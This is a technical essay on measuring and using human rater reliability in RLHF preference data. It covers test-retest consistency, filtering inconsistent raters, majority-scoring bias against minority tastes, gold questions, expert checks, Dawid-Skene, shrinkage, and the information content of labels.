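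*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes one of the few repeat tests on actual preference comparisons. Participants compared pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories, with one answer written using personal information about them and the other written without it. Three days later, ten of them judged the same pairs again. They favoured the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68%. The rate was 74% where they had first called one answer "much better" and 59% where they had called it "slightly better", though with so few comparisons that gap could be chance. Some of the changed judgments may have been moves to "about the same" rather than to the other answer.

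These participants were judging answers to their own questions, so it's hard to think of anyone better qualified, yet they changed about a third of their preferences within three days. The researchers responded by selecting comparisons instead of raters, training and testing their reward model only on the "much better" choices.

Raters differ in stable ways, but these differences are hard to see in a single label. In *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026) studied four people who judged whether one sentence follows from another and explained their choices in writing. A classifier given one label and its explanation identified the person 57% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Given the average of 50 labels and their explanations, it was right 96% of the time. Some of the differences were in writing style, such as the length of explanations, so labels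 alone would identify people less accurately.

*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) reports that readers comparing pieces of creative writing disagreed in a way that seems closer to stable differences in taste. The researchers fitted a separate statistical model to each reader's choices to see which qualities predicted them. They found that some readers cared more about a clear story and others about emotional immediacy, and the readers' comments supported this pattern.

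When raters disagree, a developer therefore has to allow for both error and differences of opinion. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) points out that even on subjective tasks, human error and lapses of attention add noise to any real disagreement.

Combining the two kinds of agreement might help to separate the causes. Abercrombie and colleagues suggest that when raters match their own earlier answers but not each other's, they probably have different perspectives. When they match neither, the item may be ambiguous or difficult, or the raters may be doing poor work. The reasoning is sensible, but their test did not support it. Two researchers sorted the items into subjective, ambiguous and straightforward, and these categories had no significant relationship with either kind of agreement. The two researchers also had great trouble agreeing on how to sort the items.

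How raters read may be a better clue to their reliability. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) reports that raters who agreed with each other were more likely to have re-read the text, while raters who disagreed were more likely to have gone back and forth between the two answers at least twice. Going back and forth looks more like indecision than carelessness, since someone skimming has no reason to do it. But a difficult comparison could cause both the indecision and the disagreement.

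In Abercrombie and colleagues' test, the least consistent worker matched their own earlier labels 67.5% of the time and the most consistent 81.5%. If that narrow range is typical of preference data, assigning comparisons to the most consistent raters would help only modestly.

### What filtering inconsistent raters changes

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that developers should find out whether a label records a preference at all before deciding how to combine it with others. They propose four checks on a rater:

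- Show the same item again later.
- Ask about the same thing in different words.
- Change the order in which items appear.
- Compare the rater's answers to different items that involve the same value.

Ghafouri and colleagues use the results to divide responses into four types. A rater may have no opinion and answer only because an answer is required, or may form a preference on the spot from whatever stands out, as with the question about the abusive parent. The label may also reflect a fault in the task, such as a confusing scale, or a genuine preference. The first two types both come from people without settled opinions, but the researchers would treat them differently. They would exclude or downweight a response with no opinion behind it, whereas they consider it reasonable to train on a weak preference, such as when someone picks answer A in 75% of contexts.

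None of the checks catches a rater who consistently interprets the question differently. If Ana takes "helpful" to mean informative and Ben takes it to mean comforting, both can pass every check and still disagree about most answers.

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistency in two datasets, the first being PRISM, the source of the comparison about the South African president. They found 44 cases in which a participant gave identical exchanges scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale, and attributed 25 to the participant having no opinion. For example, one participant scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. They classed another 14 as preferences formed on the spot, including a case where a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model was scored 87 and 54. They chose these cases because the scores conflicted,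 so the breakdown doesn't show how common each type is in PRISM as a whole.

In the second dataset, PluriHarms, raters scored how harmful prompts were from 0 to 100. The researchers compared each rater's scores for prompts that one researcher had judged to mean the same thing. In 16.7% of these comparisons, the rater's two scores were more than 30 points apart. One rater gave 100 to a request for help with overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a rewording of it. Some raters may have seen real differences between the prompts, however.

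Their most striking result is that filtering out inconsistent raters flipped the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. To get this, they grouped the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and gave each rater a score for each theme:

$$\text{inconsistency ratio} = \frac{\text{variance of the rater's scores within the theme}}{\text{average variance of random sets of the rater's scores}}$$

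A ratio well below 1 means that the rater scored prompts on one theme more alike than an equal number of prompts picked at random. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as a sign of a real opinion. They repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt and took the majority verdict, counting scores above 50 as harmful. They compared the verdicts from all raters with those from only the raters whose ratios were below the median, and with those from only the raters above it.

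The 18.6% may overstate the filter's effect. According to a more detailed account in the same work, 17 prompts flipped when only the steadier half of raters voted, and 11 flipped when only the less steady half did. If the 18.6% combines both counts, removing the less steady raters flipped about 11% of prompts.

The ratio compares scores for different prompts on the same theme, so it also doesn't test whether people give the same answer to the same prompt twice. Suppose the privacy prompts range from deleting your own data from a website to finding a stranger's home address. A rater who scores them from 5 to 95 will tend to have a higher ratio than one who scores them all around 90, but may just be drawing sensible distinctions.

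This matters because the half of raters with low ratios scored prompts 13 points more harmful on average than the other half. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistent raters tend to be more lenient. But the ratio may partly measure leniency itself, because someone who considers everything about privacy harmful will give high scores that vary little. Under either explanation, a filter meant to remove noise also made the labels stricter. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still an open question whether such filtering produces a better reward model.

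They couldn't find a quick way to screen raters in advance either. Age, education, politics and a range of psychological measures explained little or none of the variation in the ratios, and there was no separate cluster of bad raters.

### When the majority sets the standard

A hypothetical example shows how scoring raters by agreement with the majority, as iCrowd does on tasks without known answers, affects raters with a minority taste. Of 100 careful raters, 70 prefer short answers and 30 prefer long ones. Length decides which answer they prefer in half of the comparisons, and all the raters agree on the rest.

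Suppose raters are scored by how often they agree with the majority, and half of the comparisons depend on length. If 70 raters prefer short answers and 30 prefer long ones, the majority prefers the short answer in each of those comparisons. If all 100 agree on the other half, the 70 score 100% and the 30 score 50%. Someone who flips a coin on every comparison also scores 50% on average, so any cutoff above 50% removes the 30 along with the coin flippers.

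The developer might see this as an improvement, because two randomly chosen raters agreed on 58% of the comparisons about length before the cut (0.7² + 0.3²) and agree on all of them afterwards. But the cut also turns a mild majority preference for short answers into a rule in the reward model. When the labels split 70 to 30, the Bradley-Terry formula scores the short answer 0.85 higher than the long one. When the labels are unanimous, no gap between the scores is large enough to fit them perfectly, so training keeps pushing the scores apart until something else stops it.

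By the majority's standard, the 30 raters are wrong on every comparison about length. A system that estimates reliability by topic could therefore reverse their answers, as Karger and colleagues' measure assumes a requester can, and count each of their votes for the long answer as a vote for the short one.

Half is a high share of comparisons for one issue to decide. In MultiPref, raters disagreed on 39% of comparisons, and length played a part in 38% of those disagreements, or about 15% of all comparisons. If length decided only 15% of comparisons, a careful rater with the minority taste would score 85%, and a sensible cutoff might not exclude them. But a rater with the majority taste who flips a coin on a fifth of all comparisons would score 90%, so a system that sends work to the highest scorers would still choose the careless rater over the careful one. People can also be in the minority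 on several things at once, such as length, formatting and humour.

Zhang and colleagues found that standard reward models predicted similarly strong preferences whether or not raters disagreed about a comparison, even when trained on every individual label. A reward model that predicts a range of scores for each answer was better at identifying comparisons that divided raters.

### Scoring raters without removing a minority

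The table shows how four raters from the original example, where half the comparisons depend on length, would score under different methods. The last column assumes that raters don't remember their first answer.

| Rater | Agrees with the majority | Agrees with raters who share their taste | Correct where all careful raters agree | Repeats own answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, likes short answers | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
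| Careful, likes long answers | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Likes short answers, flips a coin on 20% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 82% |
| Flips a coin every time | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Only the first method confuses the careful minority with the coin flippers. The others have costs of their own.

*NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) scores raters within groups. Its model assumes that each group has its own correct answer to each item, and that a rater either gives their group's answer or responds at random. It jointly estimates the groups' answers and the share of each rater's responses that are not random. That share is similar to the care rate η, except that the model assumes careful members of the same group agree.

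A test of the method on simulated data used 150 raters, a fifth of them in a minority group. The method's estimates of rater competence correlated at 0.81 with true competence, against 0.58 for a similar model with one correct answer per item. This was a favourable test because the simulated data followed the method's assumptions. On real data, with groups based on raters' age, gender, race and education, the method helped predict judgements of politeness but made no significant difference for offensiveness.

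Choosing the groups is difficult. Xu and Jurgens warn that group identity doesn't reliably predict how an individual will label. A developer who sorted raters by age and gender would probably find people who like short answers in every group, and would also have to store personal data about raters. Ivey and colleagues suggest grouping raters by their past choices instead, though they didn't test this. That could produce a group of people who like long answers, but the group would also include any rater who always picks the longer answer without reading either.

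Recovering a small group's opinion takes many labels per item. In the simulations, five labels per item were enough to recover a minority's opinion with 92% accuracy when the minority made up 30% of raters, but even 15 weren't enough when it made up 10%. With five randomly assigned raters per item, 59% of items (0.9⁵) get no rater from a 10% minority, and the system can't learn a group's opinion from people outside it.

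Quotas deal with this directly, and they are a natural use of push assignment. If the system knows who belongs to which group, it can reserve two of the five places on each comparison for the minority. This gives minority raters much more work. With 1,000 comparisons and 150 raters, the 15 in the minority would have to provide 2,000 labels, or about 133 each, while the other 135 would provide about 22 each. Because a tenth of the raters now provide 40% of the labels, the developer also has to correct for the quota afterwards, counting each minority label a sixth as much as a majority label if the reward model is meant to reflect the whole crowd. It would make sense to use quotas only for comparisons where the groups are likely to differ, which excludes the Python function.

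A developer who scores raters only on factual comparisons doesn't need to group them. In the example, every careful rater gets 100% whatever their taste, and the lazy rater who always picks the longer answer does badly unless the longer answer also tends to be correct. The developer can then send comparisons about tone to anyone who passes, without checking whether they agree with the other raters.

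This seems the most practical of the three, but someone has to decide which comparisons are factual. In the example, half of the labels no longer count towards anyone's score, so it takes longer to estimate how careful each rater is. Raters who check code conscientiously may still rush through condolence letters. Easy factual comparisons are better for checking care, and specialist ones for checking knowledge. Failing a question about warfarin is a good reason not to send someone medical comparisons, but it is weak evidence of carelessness.

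The check in the last column of the table, which repeats a small share of items, requires no correct answers or groups. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that the repeats add 5% to 10% to the cost of collecting labels. But a careful person with no settled opinion can fail the check as badly as a careless one, and dropping both would leave only people with firm views.

### When the developer has written guidelines

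All of this assumes that the developer wants to learn what people prefer, but sometimes it has already decided how the model should behave and needs raters to apply that decision. If the guidelines tell raters to choose the shorter of two correct answers, the 30 who choose the longer one are making mistakes, whatever they personally prefer. The first remedy would be to tell them the rule, since careful people who understand it can presumably follow it. If they still choose long answers, it's reasonable to send those comparisons to someone else.

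The case for a single standard is strongest for questions such as when a model should refuse a request. Zhang and colleagues found that raters often disagree about refusals. If each label depends on which rater received the comparison, the model learns a mixture of policies that nobody chose. Written criteria can also keep Ana and Ben from reading "helpful" differently, a problem that consistency tests would not reveal.

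Developers have taken both approaches. Buyl and colleagues quote Anthropic as saying that, for an early dataset, it largely let crowdworkers use their own intuitions about what was helpful or harmful, hoping that a diverse crowd would make up for less intensive checking. OpenAI chose its labelers partly by how well they agreed with its own researchers. This test is reasonable if the researchers apply written guidelines. If they rely on their own taste, the test has the same problem as scoring by the majority, except that a much smaller group sets the standard.

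Guidelines also don't always settle which answer is better. Buyl and colleagues took 21 principles for chatbot behaviour and had GPT-4o judge which answer each principle favoured, in two datasets about harmful requests. In 15% to 20% of comparisons, at least two principles favoured different answers, and in others no principle favoured either. Even when the applicable principles agreed, the original raters had chosen the other answer 28.9% of the time in Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset and 14.4% of the time in Peking University's PKU-SafeRLHF.

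Those aren't error rates, because the raters hadn't been asked to follow these principles and GPT-4o can misjudge what a principle implies. But a developer could run the same calculation with its own guidelines and score raters on the comparisons that the guidelines settle. The developer can say which guideline takes priority when two conflict, but when none applies, it again needs a sample of people, including some who like long answers.

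## Measuring each rater's reliability

A developer has to infer from a rater's choices whether the rater read both answers, which usually means buying extra labels. The developer can include questions with known answers, have an expert judge some of the same comparisons, ask the rater the same question twice, or compare the rater's labels with other people's. These methods differ greatly in how many labels they need, and each misses a different kind of bad rater.

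### Gold questions

The developer mixes a few gold questions, whose answers it already knows, into each rater's work and counts how many the rater gets right. Ideally, it places them at random so that nobody knows where they are, as *A Technical Survey on Statistical Modelling and Design Methods for Crowdsourcing* (2018) describes.

When a comparison has an answer so clear that every careful rater picks it, a rater with care rate η picks it with probability (1 + η)/2. This is because the rater answers carefully a fraction η of the time and guesses at random otherwise, getting half of those guesses right on average. A rater who gets 36 out of 40 such comparisons right therefore has an estimated care rate of 0.8.

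*SemStyle* (2018) describes how the researchers built a set of gold questions for a test of image captions. They started with a small set of clear examples that they had labelled by hand, revised or removed the ones workers kept getting wrong, and then added questions on which all three workers had agreed. The platform, CrowdFlower, required workers to get at least 70% of the gold questions right. That isn't very strict for a two-way comparison, because someone who flips a coin on 60% of the gold questions and answers the rest correctly would average 70%. CrowdFlower also never showed anyone the same gold question twice, so the number of gold questions limited how much work each person could do.

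*The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) cites a rule of thumb that the number of gold questions should be the square root of the number of labels a worker provides. That means 10 for someone who does 100 comparisons and about 32 for someone who does 1,000. The rule comes from research on estimating quantities such as prices, so it is only a rough guide here. According to the same paper, if the pool of gold questions is small, the questions repeat and workers flag them.

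Few preference comparisons have an undisputed winner, which makes gold questions harder to find. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, use a reward model to look for them. The model predicts the chance that answer A wins each comparison, and the developer takes the comparisons where that chance is furthest from 50%. Human experts can then check the selection. The gold questions look like all the others because they come from the same batch. For the 10% of comparisons where the reward model was most certain, its prediction matched the recorded preference more than 90% of the time on most of the six datasets tested.

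They then recruited 90 raters on Prolific, a site for finding study participants, and asked each of them to pick the safer answer in nine comparisons. Two of the nine were gold questions, and raters who got both right earned a bonus. For 45 raters, the gold questions looked ordinary. The other 45 saw the same two questions with an added instruction to select a particular answer, a common attention check in surveys.

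| Type of gold question | Accuracy on the other seven, if both gold answers were right | If at least one was wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks ordinary | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| States which answer to select | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

Liu, Cai and colleagues conclude that ordinary-looking questions are better at identifying good raters, which is plausible, but the evidence is weak. With seven questions per rater and 45 raters per group, a difference of 4 points between the two gaps could easily be chance. The added sentences also tested something slightly different from careful reading of the answers. One gold question came from a user who wanted to make an ex feel bad on social media, and the added sentence was an instruction to select the answer that listed ways to do it. A rater who missed that instruction but read both answers carefully would have chosen the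 safer one and failed.

The raters who failed still answered about four in five of the other questions correctly. If a developer dropped everyone who missed one of two gold questions, they would lose many people who were mostly paying attention.

The main weakness of gold questions is that they only test raters on easy comparisons. In this experiment, the reward model gave each preferred answer a more than 99.99% chance of being chosen, which means a score gap of at least 9.2 in the Bradley-Terry model. A rater with only a third of the sharpness the model assumes would still get 96% of such questions right. On a pair with a gap of 1, the same rater would pick the higher-scoring answer 58% of the time, compared with 73% for someone with full sharpness. Gold questions can therefore show when Ben isn't reading, but they provide little information about how well he judges close comparisons.

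Using a reward model to choose the questions is also risky. If the model is biased toward long answers, its most confident predictions may be for comparisons where the better answer is also longer, and a rater who always picks the longer answer would pass. The developer should include some gold questions where the short answer is plainly better.

### Agreement with an expert

An expert can check both ordinary and easy comparisons. The developer draws a random sample of a rater's comparisons, has the expert judge them without seeing the rater's choices, and counts how often the two agree.

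Let p be the chance that a careful rater prefers the first answer, and q the chance that the expert does. Liu, Wang and colleagues show that a rater with care rate η agrees with the expert with probability

$$\tfrac12+2\eta\left(p-\tfrac12\right)\left(q-\tfrac12\right)$$

If p and q are both 0.95, a fully careful rater agrees with the expert 90.5% of the time and a coin flipper 50% of the time. Suppose the developer wants to pass a coin flipper no more than 5% of the time and a careful rater at least 80% of the time. The usual approximation gives about 7 checks. An exact calculation gives 8, with a pass mark of 7.

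If p and q are both 0.6, the careful rater agrees with the expert only 52% of the time, and the developer needs about 3,900 checks to tell that from the coin flipper's 50%. The number grows so fast because the agreement rate depends on both people's leanings. When p and q both move halfway towards 0.5, the gap between the careful rater's agreement rate and the coin flipper's falls to a quarter of its size, and the number of checks rises about sixteenfold.

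In practice, developers are more likely to face a rater who is careful most of the time. With p and q at 0.95, it takes about 116 checks to distinguish a rater who is careful 80% of the time from one who is always careful. Liu, Wang and colleagues estimate that on three real datasets (PKU-SafeRLHF, HelpSteer and UltraFeedback), reducing such errors to a reasonable level takes 100 to 500 checks. Their estimate is a best case because it assumes a test that makes perfect use of the labels and is given the share of people who prefer each answer. GPT-4 supplied the labels in UltraFeedback, so that dataset is weaker evidence about human raters. A fourth dataset, from Skywork, required far fewer checks because most of its comparisons have a clear winner.

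If a rater does 1,000 comparisons a week, checking a few hundred of them every week makes little sense. As Liu, Wang and colleagues point out, a company that could afford that much expert time could have the experts do the labelling, and would then have to work out how to assess the experts. The company can do fewer checks each week if it combines the results over several months, but this assumes that the rater's habits stay the same.

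Differences of taste are a worse problem than cost because they can make careful raters look unreliable. Suppose 70% of careful raters prefer the first of two condolence letters, but the expert has only a 30% chance of preferring it. A careful rater then has a 42% chance of agreeing with the expert (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7). Someone who flips a coin has a 50% chance, and so looks more reliable than the careful rater on comparisons like this.

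### Asking the same question twice

Liu, Wang and colleagues propose using each rater as their own expert, by repeating a random sample of their comparisons. If Ana reads carefully both times she may still change her mind, and the model gives this a probability of δ/2. She matches her earlier answer with probability

$$\tfrac12+\frac{\eta\,(1-\delta)}{2}$$

They argue that this method handles differences of taste. Ana can prefer short letters and the expert long ones without affecting her score. How evenly other people divide on a comparison doesn't affect it either, because the formula contains δ but not p or q. The method also saves the cost of the expert. In their simulations the method usually made fewer mistakes than even the best possible expert test, especially on PKU-SafeRLHF, where most comparisons are close.

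All of this depends on δ being small. Their main calculations of what companies gain from monitoring set δ to 0.02, meaning a careful rater changes 1% of their answers, and their sensitivity tests go up to 0.20. The ten participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* chose the same answer only 68% of the time after three days, which implies a δ of 0.64 if they were all careful.

The table compares how many checks each method needs, with the same 5% and 80% targets as before. The first row assumes that careful raters always get the gold question right.

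| Method | Full care or coin flips | Full care or 80% care |
|---|---|---|
| Gold questions | 5 | 29 |
| Expert, p and q both 0.95 | 7 | 116 |
| Expert, p and q both 0.6 | 3,900 | 96,500 |
| Same question twice, δ = 0.02 | 5 | about 40 |
| Same question twice, δ = 0.64 | 46 | 1,075 |

With δ at 0.64, repeating questions is still much cheaper than using an expert on close comparisons. But once p and q are both above 0.8, the developer learns more from an expert check than from a repeat. Ten people are too few to determine δ, which is presumably lower when the repeat comes after an hour instead of three days. With a short gap, though, raters may remember what they clicked.

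δ also probably varies between comparisons. In the *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* test, the repeat rates imply a δ of 0.52 where participants had first called one answer "much better" and 0.83 where they had called it "slightly better". If that difference is real, the closeness of the two answers affects this method too, and a careful rater who gets many close comparisons will look careless. A rater may also be in a different state the second time. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) treats this as an alternative to the standard assumption that labels vary randomly around one fixed preference.

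The most serious weakness is that raters can easily be consistent without reading the answers. Someone who always picks the longer answer will match their earlier choices every time, and the formula will give them a care rate of 1. Switching the order of the answers between the two showings catches a rater who always clicks the left one, but not a rater who always picks the longer one.

Combining checks can close this gap. *QAScore* (2022), a study of evaluating automatically written questions, included both repeated items and deliberately bad ones in each batch. Each batch had 11 ordinary questions and 9 control questions, which is a heavy overhead. A developer could do something similar with comparisons by adding three paragraphs of irrelevant text to a copy of a good answer. Almost anyone who reads both versions will choose the shorter one, including people who normally like long answers.

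### Estimating reliability from overlapping labels

If several raters have labelled the same comparisons, the developer can estimate their reliability without any of these tests. Dawid and Skene published the standard method in 1979. It starts with a guess about how reliable each rater is and uses that to work out which answers are probably right. It then scores the raters against those answers and repeats both steps with the new scores.

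Suppose Ana, Ben and a third rater, Cara, have labelled five comparisons:

| Comparison | Ana | Ben | Cara |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | A |
| 2 | A | B | A |
| 3 | B | B | B |
| 4 | B | A | B |
| 5 | A | A | B |

The developer starts by assuming that each rater is right 70% of the time and that answers A and B are equally likely to be better. One round then has two steps.

1. **Estimate the answers.** For comparison 2, Ana and Cara chose A and Ben chose B. The odds in favour of A are 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.7 to 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.3, or 7 to 3, so A has a 70% chance of being right. The majority answer also gets 70% in comparisons 4 and 5. Where all three agree, their answer gets 93%.
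2. **Estimate the raters.** Ana's accuracy is the average chance that her five labels are right. Those chances are 93%, 70%, 93%, 70% and 70%, so she gets 79%. Ben gets 63% and Cara gets 71%.

The second round uses these new accuracies. In comparison 2, where Ben disagreed with the other two, the estimated probability of the majority answer rises from 70% to 84%. In comparison 5, where Cara disagreed, it rises only to 72%. The method repeats these steps until the numbers barely change.

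The full version replaces each rater's single accuracy with a confusion matrix, a table of how often the rater gives each label for each true answer. This can capture habits such as calling too many comparisons a tie. Write C for the entries of rater j's matrix, y for the labels and π for how common each true answer is. The first step calculates the chance γ that the true answer to comparison i is t:

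$$\gamma_{it}=\frac{\pi_t\prod_j C^{(j)}_{t,\,y_{ij}}}{\sum_{t'}\pi_{t'}\prod_j C^{(j)}_{t',\,y_{ij}}}$$

The second step updates the matrices, where the indicator 1[...] equals 1 if the rater gave label k and 0 otherwise:

$$C^{(j)}_{tk}=\frac{\sum_i \gamma_{it}\,\mathbf 1[y_{ij}=k]}{\sum_i \gamma_{it}}$$

It also sets π to the average of γ over all comparisons. Each round makes the observed labels at least as probable as before, but the method can converge to a solution that isn't the best one.

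If three raters label every comparison, the same money covers a third as many comparisons. A developer that doesn't otherwise need several labels per comparison could use three raters on only a tenth of its comparisons and one on the rest, which would add 20% to the number of labels.

Dawid-Skene assumes that every comparison has one true answer and that raters make mistakes independently. On matters of taste, it has much the same problem as scoring by the majority, so in the earlier 70/30 example, the careful raters who like long answers would seem to be choosing at random. Shared bad habits also distort its estimates. If Ben and Cara both pick the longer answer without reading, their labels will agree, and Ana will look like the unreliable one.

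### What reliability scores did for trained models

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong et al., 2026) tests whether estimates of rater reliability improve the final model. Its method, RGPO, runs Dawid-Skene with three labels (A, B or tie), drops the comparisons it estimates to be ties, and trains on the rest, giving more weight to comparisons where reliable raters agree. Before a rescaling step, a unanimous comparison has a weight of 1 and a 3-2 split between equally reliable raters has a weight of 0.03.

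The data come from MultiPref, which has 227 raters, and the individual labels in HelpSteer2. A rater's reliability score is their chance of giving the correct label, averaged over the three possible true answers, so random guessing would score about 0.33. On MultiPref, the average score was 0.646, and most raters scored between 0.5 and 0.8.

A few MultiPref raters scored below 0.4. Huang and colleagues found that most of them had labelled too few comparisons for a stable estimate. A system that assigned work by score would have turned these raters away because they were new.

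The researchers trained two models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, using DPO and two related methods, SimPO and IPO. They scored the results with AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, benchmarks in which an AI judge compares a model's answers with those of an older GPT-4 model. Adding RGPO raised the Arena-Hard score of Llama 3 trained with DPO on MultiPref from 43.7% to 46.6%. Across both datasets, RGPO improved 32 of 36 such results, 15 of them by a statistically significant amount. The four losses all came from Qwen2.5, and the largest was 1.1 percentage points.

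The gain depended heavily on the training method, averaging 8.3 points with SimPO and 1.1 points with DPO and IPO. Without RGPO, SimPO training on HelpSteer2 reduced Llama 3's Arena-Hard score from 36.9% to 6.1%. Adding RGPO raised the score to 26.1%, which was still worse than with no preference training.

It is also unclear how much of RGPO's gain came from knowing which raters were reliable, because some could have come from leaving out close comparisons. RGPO classed 29% of MultiPref comparisons as ties, while simple averaging of the labels classed 12% as ties, so RGPO trained on about a fifth fewer comparisons. The researchers tested one alternative filter, which removed labels whose raters had said they were guessing or not confident. RGPO beat it, but that filter removed only 4% of labels. A fairer test would use simple averaging and drop as many comparisons as RGPO did, starting with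 those that divided raters most.

HelpSteer2 gives another reason for doubt. The dataset doesn't say which rater gave which label, so Huang and colleagues used each label's position in the list instead. They treated all the labels in first position as one rater's, all those in second position as another's, and so on up to six. These proxy raters scored between 0.479 and 0.699. They also differed in how they scored answers, which Huang and colleagues take as a sign that the proxies capture something useful. But not every comparison has labels in the later positions, so differences between positions may come from the comparisons rather than the people.

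With DPO and IPO, RGPO gained about as much on HelpSteer2, where each "rater" may be a mixture of many people, as on MultiPref, where the rater identities are real. Accurate scores for individuals therefore probably aren't the main reason the method works. RGPO also changes only what happens to labels after collection, so its results don't show what would happen if a developer used the scores to assign comparisons.

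### Signals from ordinary work

The labels themselves contain some information about a rater's reliability. *Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025) addresses how to check chatbot users who choose between two answers to their own questions. A company can't easily give these users gold questions or repeats, but it can take one answer from a stronger model and the other from a weaker one. Careful users should choose the stronger model's answer more often, while careless users will choose each about half the time.

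If careful users choose the stronger model with probability μ, a user with care rate η chooses it with probability ½ + η(μ − ½). When μ is 0.6, it takes about 150 choices to tell a careful user from one who chooses at random. That is a lot for one user but little for a hired rater who does 1,000 comparisons a week, and none of the labels are wasted.

The choices alone can't separate μ, the probability that a careful user prefers the stronger model, from η, the probability that the user is careful. A user who is always careful, with μ at 0.6, will choose the stronger model 60% of the time. So will a user who is careful a fifth of the time and otherwise picks at random, with μ at 1. Cai and Li suggest estimating μ first by having engineers or language experts label a few tens of comparisons. That number seems optimistic given their own formula, because an estimate of 60% from 50 labels has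 a standard error of 7 points. Their main analysis also assumes that μ is the same for everyone, so someone who prefers the weaker model's style, or who asks simple questions that both models answer well, will look careless.

How raters read might also help measure their reliability. *Tracing How Annotators Think* had three raters judge each of 1,000 comparisons, with the text blurred so that they had to move the mouse over the words to read them. Pairs of raters who disagreed read slightly more slowly than pairs who agreed, at 338 milliseconds per word compared with 315, but the share of words they read was almost identical, at 57% and 58%.

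Raters often stopped before the end of an answer, and they skipped more of the one they rejected (about 22 words, compared with 16 in the one they chose). Stopping early is sensible if the first paragraph is already bad enough, though the rater could miss a mistake in the last line. A developer who penalized raters for skipping text would therefore be penalizing normal behaviour.

Speed is still useful for spotting extreme cases. *QAScore* reports that raters who passed its quality checks usually took longer than those who failed. The mouse-tracking participants all had approval ratings of at least 95% on Prolific, so probably few of them were clicking at random. Very fast answers seem a good reason to give a rater a few more gold questions. Small differences in reading speed are very weak evidence of reliability, and agreement between raters is an imperfect measure of care anyway.

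### Why the highest scores are too high

Suppose a developer has 100 raters who are all exactly 80% accurate and gives each of them 40 checks. The top scorer will typically get 37 or 38 right, or about 94%, by luck. If the developer gives that rater its most important comparisons, it will get the same 80% accuracy as from anyone else. The lowest scorer will also look worse than the others only by chance.

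Shrinkage corrects for this by pulling each score towards the average. A simple way to do it is to give every rater some imaginary past checks on which they performed at the average level. If a rater gets x right out of n, the average accuracy is m, and the number of imaginary checks is k, the corrected estimate is

$$\frac{x+km}{n+k}$$

The right value of k depends on how much raters differ in accuracy. On 40 checks, the scores of raters who are all 80% accurate would still vary by chance, with a standard deviation of 6.3 points. If the observed standard deviation is 8 points, the true differences have a standard deviation of about 5 points (8² − 6.3² is roughly 5²), and k is about 63. The rater with 38 out of 40 then gets an estimate of 86% instead of 95%. If the observed standard deviation is only 6.3 points, there is no sign that raters differ, and everyone's estimate should be 80%.

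Shrinkage can change how raters rank only when they have done different numbers of checks. With k at 63, a new rater who gets 10 out of 10 right has an estimate of 83%, while a rater who gets 92 out of 100 right has an estimate of 87% and ranks higher. The same correction would pull the estimates for MultiPref's rarely seen raters towards the average until they had done enough work to show that they differ from it.

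The most and least consistent of the 16 workers in Abercrombie and colleagues' test were 14 points apart, but the real differences between workers may be smaller. Even if all 16 had been equally consistent, chance alone would have produced a gap of roughly 11 points.

Selection rules can also account for uncertainty in the reliability estimates. *Cheaper and Better* (2015) simulated 31 workers who each answered 10 control questions. A rule that penalized workers with noisy estimates always selected fewer than ten workers, and it got better results than spending the whole budget on the workers with the highest scores. The simulated workers differed widely in accuracy, so choosing well may have helped more than it would with preference raters.

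Shrinkage can also be added to Dawid-Skene. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used the method to combine labels from two language models. It added imaginary labels to each model's confusion matrix, with more weight on correct answers than on mistakes, and used 400 human labels to set the starting values.

These problems get worse when the developer wants a separate score for each subject. If Ana has done 40 checks spread evenly over eight subjects, the developer has only five for each. Getting all five tax questions right is weak evidence that she is a tax expert. A better estimate shrinks her tax score towards her overall average and lets it move away from that average as she answers more tax questions.

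## Choosing a rater for each comparison

Sending every comparison to the available rater with the highest estimated reliability works well when a task has a correct answer, because the requester only has to find that answer. A developer training a reward model also wants to know how much better one response is than the other, and the choices of a rater who never makes a mistake don't show that.

Barnett and colleagues illustrate the problem with two options, A and B, where A is slightly better. A perfect rater always picks A, which shows that A is better but not by how much. A less accurate rater sometimes confuses options of similar value, so they usually pick A but occasionally pick B. How often they pick B shows how small the gap is.

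### How much one label reveals

Suppose the score gap between two answers is d and the rater's sharpness is β. As before, the rater picks the higher-scoring answer with probability

$$s=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta d}}$$

The developer estimates d from how often the rater picks each answer. The estimate is better when a small change in the gap makes a large difference to s, and worse when single labels vary a lot by chance. A small change in d changes s at the rate βs(1 − s), and the variance of one label is s(1 − s). Statisticians measure the information in a label by squaring the rate and dividing by the variance:

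$$I=\frac{[\beta s(1-s)]^2}{s(1-s)}=\beta^2 s(1-s)$$

With n labels, the standard error of the estimated gap is about 1/√(nI). The factor β² makes I larger for sharper raters, but s(1 − s) shrinks towards zero as the rater becomes more certain to pick the higher-scoring answer.

| Rater's sharpness | Gap of 0.2 | Gap of 1 | Gap of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.045 |
| β = 2.4 | 1.4 | 0.44 | 0.004 |
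| β = 10 | 10.5 | 0.005 | almost 0 |

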